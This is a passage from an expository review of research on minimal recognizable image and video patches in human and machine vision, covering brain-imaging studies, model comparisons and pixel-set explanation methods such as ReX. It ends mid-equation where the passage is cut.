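If recognition depends on feedback from knowledge to perception, brain recordings might detect that feedback. Holzinger, Ullman and colleagues used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, in *Minimal Recognizable Configurations Elicit Category-selective Responses in Higher Order Visual Cortex* (2019). They analyzed scans of 18 people who viewed MIRCs and sub-MIRCs of faces, objects and places, as well as scrambled pictures. No participant saw both a MIRC and its own sub-MIRC.

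Five areas of the higher visual cortex that respond most to faces, objects or places were more active for MIRCs of their category than for sub-MIRCs. In the early visual cortex, which handles simple features such as edges, neither kind of patch produced significantly different activity from scrambled pictures. The drop in recognition therefore seems to arise after the brain detects edges.

Four of the five areas also responded more to sub-MIRCs of their category than to scrambled pictures, so some information about the object reaches these areas even when people can't name it. That information could be a first guess that fails the check, or evidence that never reaches the threshold. Holzinger and colleagues point out that functional MRI is too slow to show which area became active first, so it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

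Casile and colleagues could time brain responses much more precisely because they recorded from 1,752 electrodes already implanted inside the skulls of 12 epilepsy patients. The patients saw each patch for one second. Responses to recognized MIRCs and unrecognized sub-MIRCs differed mostly in the temporal lobe, which includes the higher visual areas, and in the frontal lobe.

For six patients, the researchers estimated how well activity in the frontal and temporal lobes predicted later activity in the other lobe. For MIRCs, the frontal lobe's influence on the temporal lobe was stronger at first, starting at a median of 96 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The temporal lobe's influence on the frontal lobe became stronger at a median of 312 milliseconds. For sub-MIRCs, the researchers found influence only from the temporal to the frontal lobe.

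This is the most direct evidence so far for top-down processing, but the design allows a simpler explanation. The patients saw each MIRC ten times, in blocks with only two kinds of object. After a few repetitions they would have known what to expect, and the early frontal activity could reflect that expectation rather than a guess based on the patch. The timing fits this explanation, since temporal areas responded to MIRCs at a median of 208 milliseconds. The patients didn't recognize the sub-MIRCs, so they would have had weaker expectations when viewing them.

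At the end of each block, after seeing the MIRCs and the whole objects, the patients saw the same sub-MIRCs again. Recognition rose by 78 percentage points, so the sub-MIRCs contained enough information for people who knew what to look for. However, with only two objects per block, some patients may have remembered which patch went with which object. This time, brain activity changed mainly in the temporal lobe, at 17 electrodes, and at only five in the frontal lobe. If knowledge usually helped people recognize a patch through early frontal signals, we might expect to see more of those signals here.

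### Several explanations for the same patches

Each of the three explanations accounts for some of these results, and two of them account for nearly all:

| Result | Checking a guess | Moving the eyes | Accumulating evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRCs take longer than whole objects | The check takes time | Each look adds information | Weak evidence adds up slowly |
| Changing a few pixels stops recognition | An expected part is missing | No specific explanation | The evidence becomes too weak |
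| People recognize sub-MIRCs after seeing the whole object | They have the right guess to check | No specific explanation | An expected object needs less evidence |
| 45% of answers are right after 200 milliseconds without a mask | The check continues from memory | There is little time for a second look | The total keeps rising from memory |

The last result limits how much eye movements can explain. When the patch was shown for only a fifth of a second, recognition still reached 45%, about two thirds of the 69% reached with unlimited time. A mask lowered the 45% to 18%, so the brain must normally keep processing the image after it disappears. Eye movements could still account for some of the improvement with unlimited time, and eye drift may help even during a short look.

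Checking and accumulation are harder to separate, and they don't exclude each other. The brain could accumulate evidence for a horse until it has a plausible guess, then use that guess to collect better evidence. None of these studies ran the test needed to tell them apart. Researchers would need to interrupt feedback in the brain without weakening the incoming signal, and see whether people stop recognizing MIRCs but still recognize whole objects that are normally just as hard.

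The altered patches support the 2016 claim that people depend on particular features and relations. The claim that people also need a top-down process is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

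## Tests on newer networks, with occluded images and short videos

Most of the networks in these comparisons date from 2012 to 2019. Nearly all were convolutional, and the largest had been trained on about a million labeled photographs. Many later models are vision transformers, and some were trained on more than 100 million pictures, often with captions. Ullman and colleagues doubted that larger models and more training pictures would be enough for a machine to recognize minimal images as people do. Researchers could test that prediction on newer models.

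Nobody appears to have published a test of a vision transformer or a vision-language model on the 2016 patches, although it would require no new patches or volunteers. The evidence on newer models comes from photographs with parts hidden and from short videos that researchers cut down much as they did the 2016 photographs.

### Photographs behind circular masks

Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, showed the same photographs to 27 people and 24 models. Randomly placed circular masks left between 7% and 100% of each photograph visible. People saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, then saw an interrupting image, and then chose from 16 categories, such as "dog" and "car".

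People and models all did well on complete photographs. On the masked ones, vision-only models trained on less data did much worse, while vision-language models, which are trained on pictures paired with text, did better than people. The researchers suggest that language helps these models infer the hidden parts of an object. The amount of training data could also explain the result, because a vision-only model trained on more than 100 million pictures beat people too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train two models on the same pictures, one with captions and one without.

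Unlike a search for minimal patches, the experiment masked photographs at random, so the visible pieces came from all over the photograph. Even with 7% showing, a viewer might see bits of ear, leg and grass, all in their proper places. In the 2016 search, five successive crops left a single piece covering about 11% of the photograph. Tousi and colleagues also averaged accuracy over many pictures and didn't look for the point where recognition of one picture fails, which a smooth average can hide.

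The short viewing time probably made recognition harder for people, as Tousi and colleagues acknowledge. The students Benoni and Harari tested also recognized far fewer MIRCs in a masked glimpse of the same length than with unlimited time. The models' advantage over people might therefore disappear with longer viewing.

The researchers also compared the models' errors with people's. No model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other about which categories were hard. The gap was wider for which categories they confused with each other. The two best models, both vision-language models, agreed with people about half as much as people agreed with each other. Vision-language models tended to make sensible mistakes, such as calling a dog a bear. Vision-only models often answered "clock" or "bottle" whatever the picture showed, probably because the masks were round.

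Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found something similar with blurred, noisy and low-contrast photographs. They ranked 65 combinations of distortion and severity by how much each one lowered people's accuracy, to compare errors at equal difficulty. Vision-language models made errors most like people's overall, but people still agreed more with each other than with the models. The models came closest to matching people in how often two observers who both misclassify a picture give the same wrong answer, and several nearly did so at moderate difficulty.

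More training data seems to help models recognize objects from partial pictures, and some newer models make more human-like mistakes. Their answers still differ from people's, which suggests that they use partly different information. Neither experiment shows whether a newer model would fail where people do when a MIRC is reduced to a sub-MIRC.

### Reducing a video in space and time

In *Minimal videos* (2020), Ben-Yosef, Kreiman and Ullman extended the 2016 search to video. They began with 18 clips of people performing actions such as rowing, mopping and playing the violin. From each clip they took two to five frames, about half a second apart, and cropped the same 50-by-50-sample region from each. Viewers saw the cropped frames in a loop at two frames per second.

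At each step the researchers tried the usual five spatial reductions and also tried removing one frame. About 30 people saw each version, and it counted as recognizable if more than half of them named both the object and the action. A *minimal video* is a recognizable version that becomes unrecognizable after any one of these reductions.

The search found 20 minimal videos. Each had two greyscale frames, on average about 20 samples across, for a total of roughly 800 brightness values. An original clip had about 40 million color values. Still, 71% of viewers recognized the minimal videos, compared with 94% for the originals. Spatially reducing the minimal videos lowered the rate to 28%, and removing a frame lowered it to 16%. In the mopping video, for example, 69% of viewers recognized the action from two alternating frames, but only 3% did from one frame alone and 6% from the other.

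Removing a frame takes away part of the picture as well as the movement. To find out which mattered, the researchers showed the two frames side by side, which kept every pixel of the minimal video but removed the movement. The action was recognized by 27% of viewers, not significantly more than the 21% who recognized it from the better single frame, so people needed the movement. They also needed the spatial detail, because most viewers failed on the cropped videos even though cropping removed little of the movement.

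Spatial information and motion could each make up for a lack of the other. In six examples, viewers could recognize a single frame once the researchers added at most 204 pixels to it. In another six tests, viewers could recognize a cropped video once it had one more frame. This qualifies the claim that minimal patches reveal features critical for recognition, because whether a feature is essential depends on what else the viewer can see. The movement of the violinist's bow, for example, may be essential in one minimal video but unnecessary when a single frame shows more of the elbow.

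### Networks on minimal videos

Existing networks initially did very badly on these videos. Ben-Yosef and colleagues tested two versions of C3D, a type of network whose filters span several frames as well as an area of the picture. One version recognized none of the 20 minimal videos, and the other recognized one. When any of a network's top five guesses counted, the totals rose to two and four. These networks had been trained only on full clips, so the tiny greyscale ones differed from their training data, much as small patches did for the models of 2016.

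The researchers therefore trained a C3D network on 25 small rowing videos and 10,000 small videos of other things. The trained network separated new rowing videos from the rest with an average precision of 0.94. They also trained VGG19, which processes one frame at a time, on the same videos. As in 2016, they set each network's threshold to match human performance, so that it accepted 78% of the minimal rowing videos.

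| Observer | Gap after a reduction in space | Gap after removing a frame |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| C3D | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| VGG19 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

(The paper's summary table swaps the two kinds of reduction. The figures here follow its text and methods.)

C3D accepted the cropped and coarser videos almost as often as the minimal ones, which matches the 2016 result. Its acceptance rate fell sharply when a frame was removed, as people's did, but probably for a different reason. C3D automatically rejects a video in which nothing moves, so the researchers replaced the missing frame with a frame of noise. The network then rejected all of these videos, which it could do by detecting the noise, without using any information about how people row.

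The researchers also collected 30 videos that C3D had mistaken for rowing. People mistook none of them for rowing, while the network's average precision on this set was 0.18. But the network was bound to do badly, because the researchers chose videos it had already got wrong. A fair comparison would also include videos that people mistake for rowing.

The gaps come from a single action and a few dozen videos, and the researchers chose pairs with a large drop in human recognition. The gaps support the 2016 finding for a new kind of input, but they don't show whether it holds for newer networks.

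### Kitchen videos and a vision transformer

The kitchen study by Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues comes closer, because its model, Side4Video, is built on a vision transformer. The transformer comes from OpenCLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. The researchers left the transformer unchanged and used 67,179 other kitchen videos to train a small network alongside it, which combines information from eight frames per video.

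The 36 test videos, which lasted 2.35 seconds on average, came from candidates sorted by a different model, MOFO. Half were "Easy", meaning MOFO's confidence in its answer was above 60%, and half were "Hard", meaning the right answer wasn't among its top five. The search for human MIRCs used only corner crops, went up to seven levels deep and drew on answers from 4,360 people. The resulting collection, Epic-ReduAct, contains 8,151 videos, including a version of every MIRC with its frames out of order.

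Human recognition fell by 31 to 43 percentage points from MIRC to sub-MIRC, depending on the verb. The model's confidence changed much less, ranging from a 2-point rise for "close" to a 19-point fall for "turn on".

The model's figures depend on a threshold. For each verb, the researchers took the average human recognition rate on the MIRCs and set the threshold $t$ so that the same share of MIRCs had a model confidence of at least $t$. They then averaged the change in confidence over the pairs whose MIRC had passed. If $c$ is the model's confidence in the right verb and $P$ is the set of those pairs, each with a MIRC $m$ and a sub-MIRC $u$, the gap is

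$$G = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(m,u)\in P}\bigl(c(m) - c(u)\bigr), \qquad P = \{(m,u) : c(m) \ge t\}$$

For "put", people recognized 59% of the MIRCs, and 59% of them had a model confidence above 0.15. Among these, confidence rose by an average of 1.05 points after the crop, so the gap was −1.05.

### When a crop raises confidence

In one video of someone putting something down, the model's confidence in "put" was 39% for the MIRC and 56% for a sub-MIRC. People did worse on the sub-MIRC, a smaller crop that fewer than half of them recognized.

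Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues first explain this by suggesting that the crop removed background that had interfered with recognizing the action. Their measurements don't fit that explanation well. They had outlined the active hand, the object it was handling and the other objects in each video, and calculated how much of each remained in a crop. The sub-MIRC contained less than 2% of the handled object and about 29% of the hand, half as much as the MIRC. It kept about 22% of the surrounding objects, only slightly less than the MIRC. The model became more confident as the action disappeared, so it was probably relying on the surroundings, as the researchers conclude later in the paper.

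A second "put" video gave a similar result. One crop kept most of the hand and the object but lost 96% of the surrounding objects, and the model classified it as "close". Another crop from the same video kept 3% of the object, under 1% of the hand and 79% of the surroundings, and the model still classified it as "put".

These are individual cases, and they have another possible explanation. If Side4Video tends to answer "put" whenever it can't recognize the action, it will also classify small pieces of "put" videos correctly. Farahat and colleagues had the same problem with some animal photographs.

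Averaged over all the videos, crops that made people fail removed 24% of the handled object. Rybansky and colleagues likewise found that people stopped recognizing an action when a crop removed the object or areas with strong edges, while the hand mattered only slightly. For the model, crops that turned a right answer wrong removed about 14% of the object, as did crops after which it answered correctly. But crops that turned a right answer wrong removed more of the surroundings (9.7%) than crops that turned a wrong answer right (5.9%). That fits a model that depends on context, although the difference is small.

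### Shuffled frames

To test how much the order of events matters, the researchers divided each of the 474 MIRCs into five blocks and rearranged the blocks so that no neighboring ones stayed together. Human recognition then fell below 50% for 345 of the MIRCs (73%).

Human recognition fell by about 25 points on average after shuffling, compared with 37 after cropping, and the researchers conclude that people depend more on spatial information than on the order of events. Part of that difference comes from how they selected the videos. A crop of a MIRC counted as a sub-MIRC only if fewer than half of the viewers recognized it, while all the shuffled videos counted, including the 129 that people still recognized. This selection would make the average drop larger for crops even if cropping and shuffling generally reduced recognition by the same amount.

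Shuffling made the model more confident for 60% of the videos of washing, cutting and peeling, and for 26% of the videos of actions such as opening, taking and pouring. Order plausibly matters less for washing, which looks much the same at every moment, than for opening, which looks like closing in reverse. However, the researchers grouped the verbs after seeing that their results differed, so the difference between groups needs a test on new videos.

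### Problems with the kitchen gaps

A small gap can mean that the model recognizes both versions of a video or that it recognizes neither. For "serve", the model's gap was 0.00 points with a standard deviation of 0.01. Confidence can hardly stay that constant after a crop unless it is close to 0 or 1. It was probably close to 0, because all the "serve" videos came from the Hard set. The other two verbs found only in that set, "peel" and "insert", also had gaps below half a point. The threshold can't correct for this, since it drops as low as needed for enough MIRCs to pass.

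The shuffled videos give another reason to suspect very low confidence. Side4Video got only 48 of the 474 right, and shuffling hardly changed its average confidence, so it was probably wrong about most of the unshuffled MIRCs too. Its recognition therefore could not fall much, as with the 2016 models trained on whole objects.

Even the sign of the model's gap is uncertain. The paper describes the model's gaps as mostly negative, but they are positive for 11 of the 14 verbs. An earlier paper, *Human vs. Machine Minds* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2025), reported mostly negative gaps for the same model on the same 36 videos. For "turn on", people had a gap of 31 points in both papers, but the model's gap was −16 in the earlier paper and +19 in the later one.

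The 2025 paper describes a different rule, closer to the 2016 one: the human recognition rate on MIRCs minus the share of sub-MIRCs that pass the threshold. Some invented confidences show how the two rules can disagree. Suppose people recognize 60% of the MIRCs for a verb:

| Model's confidence in the MIRC | Model's confidence in its sub-MIRC |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 |
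| 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 |

At a threshold of 0.30, three of the five MIRCs pass, which matches the 60%. All five sub-MIRCs also pass, so the 2025 rule gives a gap of 60 − 100 = −40 points. The 2026 rule uses only the first three pairs, where confidence falls by an average of 0.12, so it gives +12 points. It leaves out the pairs with the most room for improvement, those in which the model did badly on the MIRC.

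The change of rule may not be the whole explanation. In the 2025 paper, a worked example for "take" in the Hard set gives a gap of +23 points, but the results list −9 for the same verb and set. Until someone recalculates the gaps, the safest reading is that the model's average change, whether up or down, was small compared with the human one.

As in 2016, the crops were minimal only for people. The comparison is also between the share of viewers who answered correctly and a model's confidence, which depends on calibration. In addition, people had to describe both the action and the object, while the model's score depended only on the verb.

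The researchers also looked beyond the human MIRCs. They averaged the drops in recognition from one level to the next across all the crops in the search, leaving out cases where recognition improved. From the second level on, the human drops averaged more than 30 points, while most of the model's were under 20. But every crop in that search came from a larger one that people had recognized, and low confidence would again limit the size of the model's drops. The model's answer went from right to wrong 866 times, so it has recognition boundaries of its own. Measuring how sharp they are would require repeating the search and following the crops that the model recognizes.

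The study tested only one model, as its authors note. We would expect a small drop at human-selected crops if the 2016 pattern carried over to transformers, but also from any model that struggled with small crops.

### Current multimodal models

Vision-language models that answer questions in words are now far more capable than any model in these comparisons, but they still make mistakes about what is in a picture. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 current models 544 questions that most people find easy, some in text and some with images. One question was how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Questions on visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on these than on text questions.

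That percentage depends on how the questions were selected. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, and they favored failures that would look absurd to a person. The result shows where the remaining mistakes are concentrated on such questions, but it doesn't measure how often models misperceive ordinary pictures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions, chosen because people can reliably answer them.

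Both results are reasons not to assume that general progress has made machine vision work like human vision, but they reveal little about minimal patches. The mug question uses a complete picture, and a model can recognize every mug and still miscount them. A patch experiment removes part of an object and tests whether the rest can still be recognized. How well a model counts therefore reveals little about whether it depends on the same features as people when it names a horse.

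These models would nevertheless suit the 2016 experiment better than the classifiers did. They can name an object in their own words, as people had to, so researchers wouldn't have to choose a list of categories or an acceptance threshold. But their answers can vary. The average for the five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Researchers would therefore have to show a model each patch many times to measure how often it recognizes the object. Thirty answers from one model still wouldn't be equivalent to answers from 30 people, because they all come from the same training. Researchers would also need new photographs, since the 2016 ones have been public for ten years and a current model may have learned from them.

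## Minimal sufficient pixel sets as explanations of a classification

In a search for MIRCs, researchers start from an object and find out how little of it an observer needs to recognize it, whereas someone checking a classifier usually starts from a label it has already given. Suppose a network has labeled a brain scan "tumor", and a doctor wants to know which part of the scan led to that label. Even if the company that sells the network doesn't let anyone look inside it, the doctor can hide parts of the scan and see whether the label changes. If the label stays the same when all but a small part is hidden, that part is one kind of explanation, because it is sufficient for the label.

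### When a set of pixels is enough

Let $N(x)$ be the class that a classifier scores highest for an image $x$, and let $S$ be some of the image's pixels. In the altered image $x_S$, the pixels in $S$ keep their values and all the others take a masking value, usually zero. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, call $S$ a *minimal sufficient pixel set* if

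$$N(x_S) = N(x) \quad \text{and} \quad N(x_T) \ne N(x) \ \text{ for every } T \subsetneq S$$

The set is *sufficient* because the classifier assigns the original class from the set's pixels alone (the left-hand condition), and *minimal* because no smaller set inside it produces that class (the right-hand condition).

These sets differ from a network's MIRCs in several ways:

| | MIRC of a network | Minimal sufficient pixel set |
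|---|---|---|
| Shape | One rectangular crop | Any pixels, even scattered ones |
| Rest of the image | Gone, and the crop usually enlarged | Masked, with the set still in its place |
| Answer to preserve | The true label | The network's own answer |
| Smaller versions that must fail | A few crops, sometimes a coarser copy | Every smaller set inside it |

A crop that includes a horse's eye and its hoof must also include everything between them. A pixel set can leave out the pixels in between, so it can be much smaller, but it may also not look like any recognizable object.

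Researchers can use the set to study mistakes, because it has to preserve the network's own answer and so always exists, even for a photograph the network gets wrong, which has no MIRC. The set can be empty, because a network that labels a completely masked image "cow" needs no pixels to label a photograph "cow". Farahat and colleagues had the same problem with default answers.

A stricter kind of sufficiency doesn't depend on a masking value. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) uses *prime implicants*, minimal sets of inputs that guarantee the class whatever values the other inputs take. For a linear classifier this is easy to check. The lead of class $c$ over a rival $k$ is a constant $\delta$ plus a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights $\Delta_q$. If every input lies between 0 and 1, the worst case sets each free input to 1 where its weight is negative and to 0 elsewhere. The set $S$ therefore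 guarantees class $c$ over $k$ if

$$\delta + \sum_{q \in S} x_q \Delta_q + \sum_{q \notin S} \min(0, \Delta_q) > 0$$

and it has to pass this test against every rival.

A deep network has no such shortcut, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. The guarantee is also very hard to meet for images, since the free pixels could show a perfect photograph of something else. Most work on images therefore uses one masking value and accepts a weaker guarantee. As *MiSS* (2026) states for a similar method on three-dimensional point clouds, the result holds only for the input, division into parts, masking method and threshold used.

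### Sufficient input subsets

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed finding the smallest set of inputs that preserves a decision, which they call a *sufficient input subset*. They count the decision as preserved if the class score stays at or above a threshold $\tau$ when all other pixels are set to their average values across the data.

The procedure starts with the whole image. At each step, it tries masking each remaining pixel and permanently masks the one whose removal lowers the score least. Once every pixel is masked, it restores them in reverse order until the score reaches $\tau$, and the restored pixels form the subset. It keeps masking after the score first falls below $\tau$, although stopping there would be quicker, because the score sometimes rises again as more pixels are masked.

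The procedure then masks this subset in the original image and repeats on the remaining pixels until they can't reach the threshold. It can therefore return several separate subsets, each sufficient for the decision.

Finding the first subset takes about 308,000 runs of the network for a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it would take about 1.26 billion.

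Carter and colleagues used the subsets to compare two networks that were about equally good at reading digits. For the digit 4, the convolutional network's subsets were mostly connected strokes from a small part of the digit. The other network, which had no convolutional layers, relied on pixels spread across the whole digit. A network given the other's subsets usually didn't reach the threshold. Carter and colleagues expect the convolutional network to be more easily fooled by other characters that share a stroke with a 4.

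In beer reviews, they found a similar mismatch between a network and people. People had marked the sentences that described a beer's aroma, but those sentences alone were often not enough for the network to keep its positive prediction.

### Structured attention graphs

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, reduced the computation by dividing each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, which left 49 patches to combine rather than 50,000 pixels. They counted a combination as sufficient if it kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence. They searched for these combinations with a *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of promising combinations and adds one patch to each at every step.

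The test used the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet and a VGG network. In 80% of the photographs, ten patches (about 20% of the area) or fewer were enough. Many photographs had more than one minimal combination. The paper reports an average of about two combinations per photograph that share no patches, but its breakdown, in which 79% of photographs have only one, implies about 1.2.

The researchers then arranged the combinations in a *structured attention graph*. Each minimal combination is at the top, with smaller versions below it that each lack one more patch. The graph shows the network's confidence for every version, much as comparing a MIRC with its sub-MIRC shows how much the missing piece contributed to recognition.

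To test whether this helps people, they showed 60 students two partly hidden versions of a photograph and asked which one the network would more confidently assign to the original class. Students who saw a graph got 8.6 out of 10 right on average. Two other groups saw different kinds of heat map, which color each region by its importance, and averaged 5.4 and 5.3, hardly better than guessing. The task favored the graph, because the graph lists the network's confidence for other partly hidden versions of the same photograph. Still, another group that saw only the minimal combinations, without the smaller versions, scored significantly lower, so knowing which regions are enough doesn't tell people much about what happens when some of them are hidden.

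### A confidence threshold or the top class

A combination can keep 90% of the confidence in the original class and still be classified as something else. Suppose a network labels a photograph "fox" with a confidence of 0.30. A combination with 0.28 for "fox" passes the 90% rule even if it has 0.45 for "hyena". Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object to the rule for this reason, and add that any combination would pass if the threshold were low enough. They require the original class to still have the highest confidence.

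Their objection applies only to uncertain classifications. If the original confidence is above 0.56, 90% of it is more than half, so no other class can have a higher confidence.

If a pixel set only has to keep the same top class, it can qualify with very low confidence, because with 1,000 classes a class can rank first at barely above 0.001. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives the example of a photograph that ResNet50 labeled "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.60. The pixel set selected from that photograph kept the label, but with a confidence of 0.04. Those pixels don't seem to explain why the confidence was 0.60 for the full photograph.

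Kelly and Chockler therefore combine the two rules by requiring that the class stay on top and keep at least a fraction $\delta$ of its original confidence. This avoids both problems, but $\delta$ still has to be chosen, and the choice can matter a great deal. Keeping the class on top took about 4% of the image on average, whereas restoring the exact confidence with a set whose removal also changes the class took about 53%.

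### Why exact sets are out of reach

Proving that a set is minimal requires showing that no smaller set inside it keeps the class, while a single counterexample is enough to disprove it. A typical set in Kelly and Chockler's study has about 2,170 pixels, and the number of smaller sets inside it has more than 650 digits.

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) proved that the problem is co-NP-complete. A method that solved it quickly for every classifier would therefore also give fast solutions to many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

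Their proof turns a logical formula into a classifier. Each true-or-false variable in the formula becomes a pixel, which is visible when the variable is true. The classifier gives the class "yes" if the formula is true or all the pixels are visible, but not both. If no values of the variables make the formula true, only the complete image gets "yes", so the full set of pixels is minimal and sufficient. If some values do, either a smaller set also gets "yes" or the complete image doesn't, so the full set isn't both minimal and sufficient. A quick test for minimality would therefore also quickly determine whether a formula can ever be true, which is a famously hard problem.

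If adding pixels never lost the class, as the monotonicity assumption says, it would be easy to check that a sufficient set is minimal. Any smaller sufficient subset would stay sufficient as pixels were added back, until only one pixel of the original set was missing. Removing each pixel once would therefore be enough to check the set, which takes about 2,170 runs for a typical set. *MiSS* makes this assumption so that it can skip combinations of pixels. But image classifiers often violate it, as Srivastava and colleagues found with crops, so removing one pixel at a time can miss a much smaller sufficient subset.

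### How ReX finds an approximate set

Chockler and colleagues wrote a program called ReX that settles for an approximate answer. It needs only the classifier's answers, not its internal workings. It works as follows:

1. Split the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Mask the rectangles in every combination and run the classifier on each result.
3. Give each rectangle a *responsibility* for the class. This is $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of rectangles in the smallest minimal sufficient combination that includes it, or zero if there is none.
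4. Take a combination that kept the class and split one of its rectangles into four again, while the others stay visible. Then do the same for the others.
5. Stop when the pieces have fewer than ten pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
6. Repeat everything from new random splits, 20 times by default, and average the responsibility of each pixel.
7. Mask the whole image and restore the pixels in order of responsibility until the original class returns.

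(The formula in step 3 follows the paper's definition and its worked example. The pseudocode counts masked rectangles instead, which would give different values.)

An invented example shows steps 2, 3 and 7. A classifier labels a photograph "horse", and the four rectangles contain the head, the back, the legs and some grass. Four rectangles have 15 combinations with something visible. The classifier has already labeled the complete image, so 14 remain:

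| Visible rectangles | Answer |
|---|---|
| Any one | Not horse |
| Head and back | Horse |
| Any other two | Not horse |
| Head, back and legs | Horse |
| Head, back and grass | Horse |
| Head, legs and grass | Horse |
| Back, legs and grass | Not horse |

Four combinations keep the class, but only two are minimal. One is the head and back, since neither is enough alone. The other is the head, legs and grass, since the classifier needs all three when the back is missing. The remaining two combinations contain the head and back plus something unnecessary.

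The head and back each have a responsibility of 1/2, and the legs and grass each have 1/3. ReX restores the head first, but the classifier doesn't output "horse" until ReX also restores the back. ReX therefore returns the head and back as the explanation.

In a real image, ReX estimates the order from averages over random splits, so the order can be slightly wrong. If the legs ranked above the back, ReX would restore the head, the legs and then the back, and stop there. That set keeps the class, but the legs are unnecessary. ReX's sets are *approximately minimal* in the sense that each is always sufficient, given the masking value, but may contain unnecessary pixels, and a smaller sufficient set may exist elsewhere.

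ReX returns only the first set it reaches, so in the example a user would not learn that the grass can help. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) found that classifiers accept more than one set for many images, and in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* they extended the method to find several. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tire alone was enough for ResNet50, and so was the front tire with a sliver of the area around the rear one.

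### How good the approximation is

Nobody knows the true minimum for a real photograph, but methods can still compete to find smaller sets. Chockler and colleagues ranked the pixels with ReX and with several older tools, then restored them in order until the class returned. These are the average shares of the image for ImageNet photographs:

| Source of the ranking | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
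| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |

(LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's answers for partly hidden images, and Grad-CAM uses the activity of a late layer.)

ReX found the smallest sets for all three networks, in about six seconds per image. But the size of a set depends heavily on the tool, as the ViT column shows. Grad-CAM alone would have suggested that this vision transformer needs most of the photograph. The 16.9% is also only an upper limit, and a better search might lower it further.

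In photographs where people had outlined the objects, an average of only 64% of the pixels in ResNet50's sets lay inside the outline. Some of the other pixels may belong to another object that the network had named instead, but the figure fits the earlier finding that many of a network's minimal patches are mostly background.

### Fifteen networks compared

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake used ReX to compare 15 networks, three from each of five families. They chose 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random, half from the validation set, which has public labels, and half from the test set. They used the same settings and random seed for every network.

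| Family | Average share of the image in the set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

(Each range covers the three networks in a family. The figures are for the 500 validation photographs.)

The differences between families were statistically significant, as were the differences within every family except Inception. A smaller test on 50 photographs from another collection, Caltech-256, also found a difference between families.

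The order of the families may not hold for other networks, though. In this comparison, two of the three ViTs needed a smaller share of the image than the ResNets, and the third needed only slightly more. In the ReX paper, a ViT needed five times as much as a ResNet. A network's size and training seem to matter as much as its basic design.

For all 15 networks, the sets were larger for wrong answers than for right ones. After allowing for differences between networks, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake estimate that sets for wrong answers cover 2.6 percentage points more of the image, with a standard error of 0.4. They suggest checking the answer when a set is unusually large for a given network.

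The size of the minimal set would be a weak warning sign of a wrong classification in practice. The largest network, EVA Giant, needed 5.2% of the image on average when it was right and 6.5% when it was wrong. Sets vary a lot in size from one photograph to the next, so many right answers will have larger sets than many wrong ones. The researchers say that the practical use may be limited. The difference also doesn't show that large sets cause mistakes, since a cluttered or ambiguous photograph could easily lead to both.

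### Different pixels for the same answer

The networks also relied on different parts of the photographs. The researchers took the most accurate network from each family and measured how much their sets overlapped with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common:

$$D(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The average ranged from 0.14 for EVA and Inception to 0.30 for ConvNeXt and ViT.

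The low values come partly from the difference in size. If one set covers 5.2% of the image and the other 22.4%, as for EVA and Inception, the coefficient can't exceed 0.38, even when the larger set contains all of the smaller one. But two sets of these sizes scattered at random would have a coefficient of about 0.08, so 0.14 is still not much agreement.

The most accurate networks all classified one photograph of a grey fox as "hyena". Their minimal sets lay around the middle and rear of the body, and none included the tail, where a person would look for the black stripe and tip. In another photograph, EVA and a ConvNeXt had very similar sets, but EVA classified the image as "home theater" and the ConvNeXt as "television". The location of a set therefore doesn't show what information a network uses from those pixels.

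Some of the disagreement could also come from the search. A photograph often has several sufficient sets, so a small change in ReX's ranking can move the result to a completely different part of the image. Using the same random seed for every network doesn't remove this problem. A fair comparison requires measuring how much the sets vary when the search runs repeatedly on one network.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, measured this with a different method, called SEAMS. Instead of keeping or hiding each pixel, SEAMS gives it a weight between 0 and 1 and mixes the original pixel with replacement content, made from blurred and distorted copies of the same image. This *soft mask* can change gradually, so the program can improve it in small steps, as in training a network. It adjusts the mask to make the following quantity as small as possible:

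$$\bigl(g(\tilde{x}) - g(x)\bigr)^2 + \lambda\alpha$$

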